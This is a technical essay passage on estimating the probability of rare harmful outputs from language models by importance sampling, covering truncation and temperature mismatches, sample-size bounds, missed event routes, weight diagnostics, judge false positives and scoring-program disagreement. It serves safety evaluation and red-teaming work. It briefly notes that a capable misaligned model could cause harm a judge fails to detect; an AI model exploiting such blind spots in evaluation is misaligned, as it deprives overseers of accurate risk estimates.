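Suppose every answer to a harmful request opens with "Sure", "Here" or "I", and the model complies after the first two and refuses after "I". The target model gives "Sure" a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and "Here" 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the event probability μ is 10⁻⁴. Steering changes the probabilities to 0.70 for "Sure", 0.05 for "Here" and 0.25 for "I". If the software samples the steered model with top-p at 0.9, it keeps "Sure" and "I", whose probabilities sum to 0.95, and discards "Here". As the evaluator makes more draws, the estimate converges to 6 ×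 10⁻⁵, which is 40% too low.

The problem is hard to detect from the weights. Their expected value over all draws, including those where the event doesn't occur, equals the total probability that the target model gives to outputs the proposal can produce. This would be 1 if the proposal could produce every output the target model can. Here it is 0.99996, a difference too small to detect with a practical sample size. A more sensitive check is to add up, at each step, the target model's probability for the tokens that the proposal discards. At the first token, the total is 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the lost outputs could substantially change an estimate of 6 × 10⁻⁵, but the check can't determine whether they belong to the event.

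The simplest remedy is to sample the proposal without truncation and accept some garbled draws. If the deployed model uses truncation, the evaluator can restrict the steered model to the tokens that the target model keeps at each step, so that both can produce the same set of outputs. This requires running the two models side by side, which token-level mixing already does. Angell and colleagues point out that mixing in any share of the target model restores the missing support.

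The opposite mistake is to leave the deployed settings out of the target model. If the model in the example runs with top-p at 0.9 in deployment, it always opens with "I" and never complies, but its raw probabilities give an estimate of 10⁻⁴. If it runs without truncation at temperature 0.7, the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities is raised to the power 1/0.7. The two harmful openings then have a combined probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the raw probabilities overstate the risk by a factor of about 70. At a temperature above 1, they would understate it.

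The evaluator can detect this mistake from the deployed system's ordinary outputs. For each token drawn, the evaluator records −log p and the entropy of the model's distribution at that step. If p is right, the entropy is the expected value of −log p, so the two should have about the same average over many tokens. If the deployed system uses a low temperature or truncation, the average −log p will be lower than the average entropy.

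### How length multiplies the weights

The logarithm of an output's weight is a sum over its tokens, so small differences between the two models accumulate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number of draws needed to bring μ̂/μ close to 1 is roughly e^L, where L is the KL divergence from q*, the target model restricted to the event, to the proposal q.

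The full result allows for variation in the weights. With N = e^(L+t) draws,

average of |μ̂/μ − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2 · √P(log(w/μ) > L + t/2)

where P refers to outputs drawn from q*. With only N = e^(L−t) draws, the chance that the estimate reaches even a fraction 1 − δ of the true value is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(log(w/μ) ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ)

Since L is the average of log(w/μ) over q*, both bounds become small once t is well above the typical spread of log(w/μ) around that average. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the best constants, so the theorem gives an order of magnitude but is of little use for working out how many draws a 10% error takes.

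The divergence L is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over texts from q*. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token output has L = 10 and needs about 22,000 draws. The value of e^L rises steeply with length:

| Divergence per token | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 1.6 | 7.4 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 nats | 12 | 22,000 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.1 nats | 148 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

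Like the variance split in the first section, L has one part for missing the event and another for hitting it in the wrong proportions. With r for the proposal's hit rate, and P and Q for the target model's and the proposal's shares inside the event,

L = ln(1/r) + KL(P ‖ Q)

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* to show that r is at least e^(−L). A proposal that hits the event once in 1,000 draws therefore has an L of at least 6.9. A high hit rate doesn't imply a small L, because the second term can be large. For direct sampling, the second term is zero and e^L is 1/μ.

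The theorem often gives a far smaller number of draws than the variance does. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples is equivalent to a 100-token text in which each token is one of two words. The target model picks the first word 70% of the time and the proposal 50%. Here L is 8.2, which gives about 3,700 draws, but the average squared weight is 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million. Most of that variance comes from a few enormous weights that a typical run never draws. The number of draws needed also depends on the spread of log(w/μ). Its standard deviation is about 3.9, and adding that to L raises 3,700 draws to about 180,000. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives minimum sample sizes from several divergences and finds that KL and χ² give sharper bounds than symmetric measures of distance.

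An evaluator can't compute L without knowing q*, and the sample's standard error is a poor substitute. Chatterjee and Diaconis ran the 100-token example, where the true value is exactly 1, with sample sizes from one to a million. The standard error computed from the weights stayed fairly small throughout, even where the estimate was wrong. They also prove that, with high probability, a test of this kind will be passed by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however hard the problem is. That sample size is astronomical, so the theorem itself has little practical use, but the example shows that the standard error can also mislead at ordinary sample sizes.

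They suggest using the largest weight's share of the total instead, averaged over repeated samples, and treating a share below 0.01 as a sign that the sample is big enough. In the 100-token example, this share correctly stayed high in small samples. It works well for long outputs, where the usual symptom is that two or three hits hold most of the weight.

Possible remedies are steering fewer tokens, as Angell and colleagues do by switching back to the target model, resampling during generation so that the errors add instead of multiplying, and penalizing each token's divergence during training. Yang and colleagues reduced the number of draws more than a million-fold for their rarest events, whether the texts had 10, 30 or 50 tokens, and suggest that the per-token penalty may explain this. The kind of event probably also matters. A change of style affects every token, but making one unusual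 token appear requires a large change in one place, so the total divergence need not grow with length.

Fifty tokens is short by current standards. Angell and colleagues propose extending their method to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and to conversations with several turns. The reasoning would count towards the weight even if the judge received only the final answer, and a conversation's weight would be the product of the weights of all the model's turns. A 5,000-token chain of reasoning with a divergence of 0.005 nats per token has L = 25, which would require about 7 × 10¹⁰ draws.

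### An event with two routes

The rule of e^L draws relies on log(w/μ) staying near its average. It fails badly when an event has separate parts and the proposal concentrates on only one of them. Suppose the target model can reach the event by two routes, each with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵, so μ = 10⁻⁴. The proposal samples the first route with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 10⁻⁶.

In 1,000 draws, the evaluator should expect 500 hits on the first route, each with a weight of 10⁻⁴. Together they contribute 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimate, half the true value. The second route does not appear in 99.9% of runs. In those runs, about half the draws are hits, the hits all have the same weight, and the effective sample size among them is about 500. In the remaining 0.1%, a draw from the second route has a weight of 50 and adds 50/1,000 = 0.05 to the estimate, which is 500 times the true value.

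With this proposal, a 10% error takes 25 million draws, compared with one million for direct sampling, because the relative variance per draw is about 250,000. By the rule, about 700 draws should be enough, since L is only 6.6. But L is an average of two very different values. log(w/μ) is 0 on the first route and 13.1 on the second, and q* takes each route half the time.

Beh and colleagues replace the rule with an exact condition. As problems get harder and samples grow, μ̂/μ converges to 1 if and only if

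w(y) / (N·μ) → 0, for outputs y drawn from q*

The left side is the amount that y would add to μ̂/μ if it appeared in the sample. The condition therefore means that no single typical event output of the target model could noticeably move the estimate. In the two-route example, an output on the first route would add 0.001 and one on the second would add 500, so the condition fails at 1,000 draws.

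An evaluator can turn this into a practical test by collecting event outputs from elsewhere, such as user reports, direct draws or another method's hits. Running both models over each output gives its weight, even if the proposal never produced it. With the estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in place of μ, an output on the second route would score 1,000, a clear warning. A single exact sample from q* has a 50% chance of being on that route, and five samples have a 97% chance of including at least one that is. Outputs that aren't exact samples from q* need more care, because a bizarre answer that an attacker extracted may have a huge weight and still belong to a group of outputs that adds almost nothing to μ.

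SMC can lose a route too, if one bad round of resampling removes every particle on it.

### What the tail of the weights can show

The best-known diagnostic for importance weights uses the largest ones. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the weights above a high threshold. The shape parameter k measures how heavy the tail is. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states that the m-th moment of the fitted curve exists only if k is below 1/m, so the curve has a finite variance only if k is below 0.5 and a finite mean only if k is below 1.

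*Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) fits the largest weights in a sample of size S, and the number it fits is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S. For 500 hits, that is the 67 largest weights. *Importance Sampling Methods for Bayesian Inference with Partitioned Data* (2022) attributes the usual cutoffs for k to experiments by Vehtari and colleagues. An estimated k below 0.5 indicates good performance, and smoothed weights remain reliable for k up to 0.7.

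Smoothing replaces the M largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve. In increasing order, the z-th of them becomes

a + (σ/k) · [(1 − (z − ½)/M)^(−k) − 1]

where σ is the fitted scale. This usually reduces the noise from the largest weights at the price of a small bias, which *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for gravitational-wave astronomers, considers acceptable in many cases because only the tail changes. The bias has an extra cost inside SMC. The proof that μ̂ is unbiased needs every weight to be right on average, and smoothed weights no longer are.

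When a language model has a length limit, the importance weights have finite variance, so the fitted k describes only the part of the tail that the sample reached. The fitted k is still useful for long outputs, where the log-weights spread out fairly evenly. In the example of 100 two-word tokens, 1,000 draws would give a k above 1, so the evaluator would know not to trust the estimate.

In the two-route example, the typical run has 500 identical weights, so the test has no tail to fit. If the wording along the first route varied a little, the weights would too, and k would probably be low, suggesting that the estimate was reliable. In the rare run that reaches the second route, the weight of 50 is 500,000 times as large as the other weights in that run. Smoothing would then tend to pull this weight down towards the curve fitted to the other 66, weakening the only evidence of the missing half.

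Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample to their own test. The proposal picks uniformly among M outputs, all with a weight of ½ except the last, which has a weight of (M + 1)/2. A sample that is large but well below M will usually miss the last output. The largest weight is then a tiny share of the total, which passes the test, but the estimate is about half the true value. Any diagnostic computed only from the sampled weights has this limit, including the effective sample size and the finite-batch χ² that led Yang and colleagues to prefer another penalty. A bad result is a good reason to reject an estimate, but the estimate can still be wrong after a good result because the sample may have missed outputs with large weights.

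### Mixtures, pooled proposals and clipped weights

As described in the section on activation steering, generating a share a of whole answers from the target model keeps every weight at or below 1/a. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. Chatterjee and Diaconis credit Hesterberg with proposing mixtures of this general kind and recommend the version in Owen and Zhou's *Safe and effective importance sampling* (2000), which adds control variates, quantities with known averages that help cancel sampling noise.

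A defensive mixture limits how much an unseen route can inflate the estimate, but it doesn't reliably find the route. With a = 0.1 in the two-route example, 1,000 draws still miss the second route 99.4% of the time, and the estimate is then half the true value. In the rare runs that do find it, the estimate is too high by a factor of 85 instead of 500. In effect, the mixture relies on direct sampling to find the second route, so no choice of a does much better overall than direct sampling alone.

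A second proposal that favours the missing route works far better. Suppose another steered model takes the second route half the time and the first with probability 10⁻⁶. But if the two models are run separately, each usually gives an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is half the true value. Averaging the estimates gives the same wrong figure, so agreement between independent proposals is weaker evidence than it seems.

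The evaluator should pool the draws instead and weight each one as if it came from the mixture of both proposals:

w(y) = p(y) / [½ · q₁(y) + ½ · q₂(y)]

Each route then has a probability of about 0.25 under the mixture, all hits have a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and 100 draws give a 10% error. However, both steered models and the target model must score every output. This scoring also helps detect outputs that the first model undersamples, because hits from the second model would have a weight of 50 under the first model alone.

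The table compares these options. The first two columns of results are for 1,000 draws.

| Sampling | Chance of reaching the second route | Estimate ÷ truth if one draw does | Draws for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal alone | 0.1% | about 500 | 25 million |
| With 10% target model | 0.6% | 85 | 4.2 million |
| With 50% target model | 2.5% | 20 | 980,000 |
| Direct sampling | 4.9% | 10 | 999,900 |
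| First proposal, weights clipped at 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.5 | never reaches it |
| Both proposals, pooled | certain | – | 100 |

Pooling requires a proposal for each route. Different surrogates, prompts or fine-tuned models are more likely to provide one than different random seeds.

Weight clipping replaces any weight above a limit c with c. This reduces the variance, but because it can only lower a weight, it can only lower the average estimate. With c = 0.1, the second route contributes 10⁻⁷ on average instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimate settles at 5.01 × 10⁻⁵. Clipping here removes the occasional huge overestimate, but leaves an underestimate that more samples won't correct. In a safety evaluation, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. *Yes, but Did It Work?* reports a smaller mean squared error for Pareto smoothing than for plain or clipped weights, but an evaluator who wants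 to avoid false reassurance shouldn't choose by mean squared error alone.

If an evaluator clips the weights, reporting the result for several limits is sensible. An estimate that keeps rising as the limit c increases depends on a few large weights. An estimate that doesn't change may be sound, or may miss a route to the output entirely. Clipping differs from setting a floor under the estimates, which Angell and colleagues did at 10⁻⁶ when comparing methods. With that floor, an estimate of zero counts as only 100 times too low against a reference probability of 10⁻⁴.

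### Judge errors

When a judge decides which answers count as harmful, the measured rate includes the harmless answers it flags by mistake, and if harm is rare, these can outnumber the real cases. Suppose the true rate of harm is 10⁻⁶ and the judge flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The flag rate is then about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times the true rate, and 100 of every 101 flagged answers are harmless.

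Subtracting the expected false positives is impractical when the output is this rare. Even if the evaluator knew the judge's false-positive rate to within 1% of its value, the remaining uncertainty would be 10⁻⁶, as large as the rate being estimated. Measuring the false-positive rate that precisely would take about 10⁸ answers already known to be harmless. A second judge that wrongly confirmed 1% of the first judge's false positives would reduce their rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, which would still double the estimate.

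Steering makes the error harder to notice. Suppose the steered model gives harmful answers 30% of the time, but the relative frequencies within the harmful answers and within the harmless ones match the target model's. A harmful answer then has a weight of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, and a harmless one about 1.4. In 1,000 draws, the 300 harmful answers give an estimate of 10⁻⁶. In about 7% of runs, a harmless answer is also wrongly flagged as harmful, which adds 0.0014 to the estimate, 1,400 times the true rate.

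In this example, the false positives are an unseen route to the event "the judge flags the answer", so the typical estimate of that event's rate is a hundred times too low. The estimate equals the true rate of harm only because the steered model rarely writes the harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags. An evaluator can't count on this, since steering might just as easily favour those answers.

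Reading the flagged answers with the largest weights is a good remedy for false positives. A hit with a weight near 1 is suspicious when the event is supposed to be rare, because the target model gives that answer about as often as the steered model does. Once the evaluator has removed the false positives among the heavy hits, any left among the unread hits can raise the estimate by at most the total weight of those hits divided by N. Reading five or ten answers carefully may be enough when a few hits carry most of the weight, but if hundreds of hits have equal weights, the evaluator needs to read a random sample.

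If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the estimate is half of what it should be, which is a small error by the standards of these methods. Misses matter more when they are concentrated in one kind of harm, because a search for steering settings or a training signal based on the same judge will miss that kind too. Angell and colleagues list judge error among their method's limitations and warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that a judge fails to detect.

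Borderline answers are another difficulty. The judge in the main test is a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, a small Google model. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B responds to a request about fake passports with a legal warning followed by "general steps". The judge scores this answer 0.75, the cutoff for harm. If many answers score exactly 0.75, moving the cutoff one step could change the estimate more than any improvement in sampling. An evaluator should therefore also report results at neighbouring cutoffs.

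### Disagreement between programs

The weight formula assumes that the evaluator knows the exact probability with which the sampler drew each token. In practice, one program may generate the text and another may score it. Even with the same model, two programs can give slightly different probabilities for the same token because they can differ in numerical precision and order of addition. Activation steering makes a mismatch more likely, because fast generation software may not let the user change activations.

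The differences do the most harm when they are consistently in the same direction. If the scoring program overstates every log-ratio by 0.01, the weight of a 200-token output is too large by a factor of e², or 7.4. Over 1,000 tokens the factor is about 22,000. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 per token do much less harm, typically changing the logarithm of a 200-token weight by about 0.14 and the weight itself by roughly 15%. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical change is a factor of four, and the average weight is 2.7 times too high, because a positive error in the logarithm raises a weight by more than an equal negative error lowers it.

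A simple way to check that the generating and scoring programs agree is to turn steering off. The evaluator generates a few hundred outputs from the target model with the first program, scores them with the second and computes the weights. Every weight should be exactly 1. If the weights drift further from 1 as outputs get longer, the programs probably differ systematically. A large jump at particular tokens suggests a mismatch in temperature, truncation or tokenization. Saving the token IDs during generation avoids the tokenization problem, because converting text back into tokens can give a different sequence.

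The best remedy is to compute both probabilities with the same program at the same precision. If the deployed model is compressed, the compressed version is the target, and its probabilities belong in the numerator. If steering stops partway through an answer, setting the later ratios to 1 instead of computing them removes their errors.

Masked decoding, weighted ensemble sampling and Markov chains whose endings come from the target model avoid the problem because they don't need a second program to score the tokens.

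### The eight cases compared

In this table, unbiased means right on average, not in every run.

| Case | Needs | Guarantees | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens and grammars | Token probabilities and a rule that a program can check at each token | Unbiased if failed draws count as zero; at least as precise per draw as direct sampling | Valid outputs that begin with tokens the model rarely picks |
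| Sequential Monte Carlo | The same, plus weights or scores that differ early in the text | Unbiased for any number of particles | Beginnings that no particle draws or that resampling drops |
| Twisted SMC | A learned score for partial text, trained on event outputs or a graded judge | Unbiased for any positive twist; exact event samples add an upper bound on log μ | Kinds of output absent from the training samples |
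| Activation steering | Access to activations, a direction for the behaviour and event outputs for tuning | Unbiased with full support | Wordings that the steered model avoids, and answers that turn harmful late |
| Altered model weights | Gradients and a surrogate for the event | Unbiased with full support | Parts of the event that the surrogate doesn't reward |
| Markov chains with tilting | A graded score and a way to continue partial outputs | Approaches the truth as the chains grow longer | Separate kinds of output that no chain reaches |
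| Weighted ensemble | A way to continue partial outputs, and bins that separate promising ones | Unbiased for any bins, and for events redefined later without looking at the sample | Events that depend on one very unlikely token |
| Randomly drawn prompts | A prompt distribution that a program can sample and, for most methods, the model's internals | Varies: exact prompt weights are unbiased, fitted activations are not | Prompts outside the test distribution, and triggers that depend on combinations of tokens |
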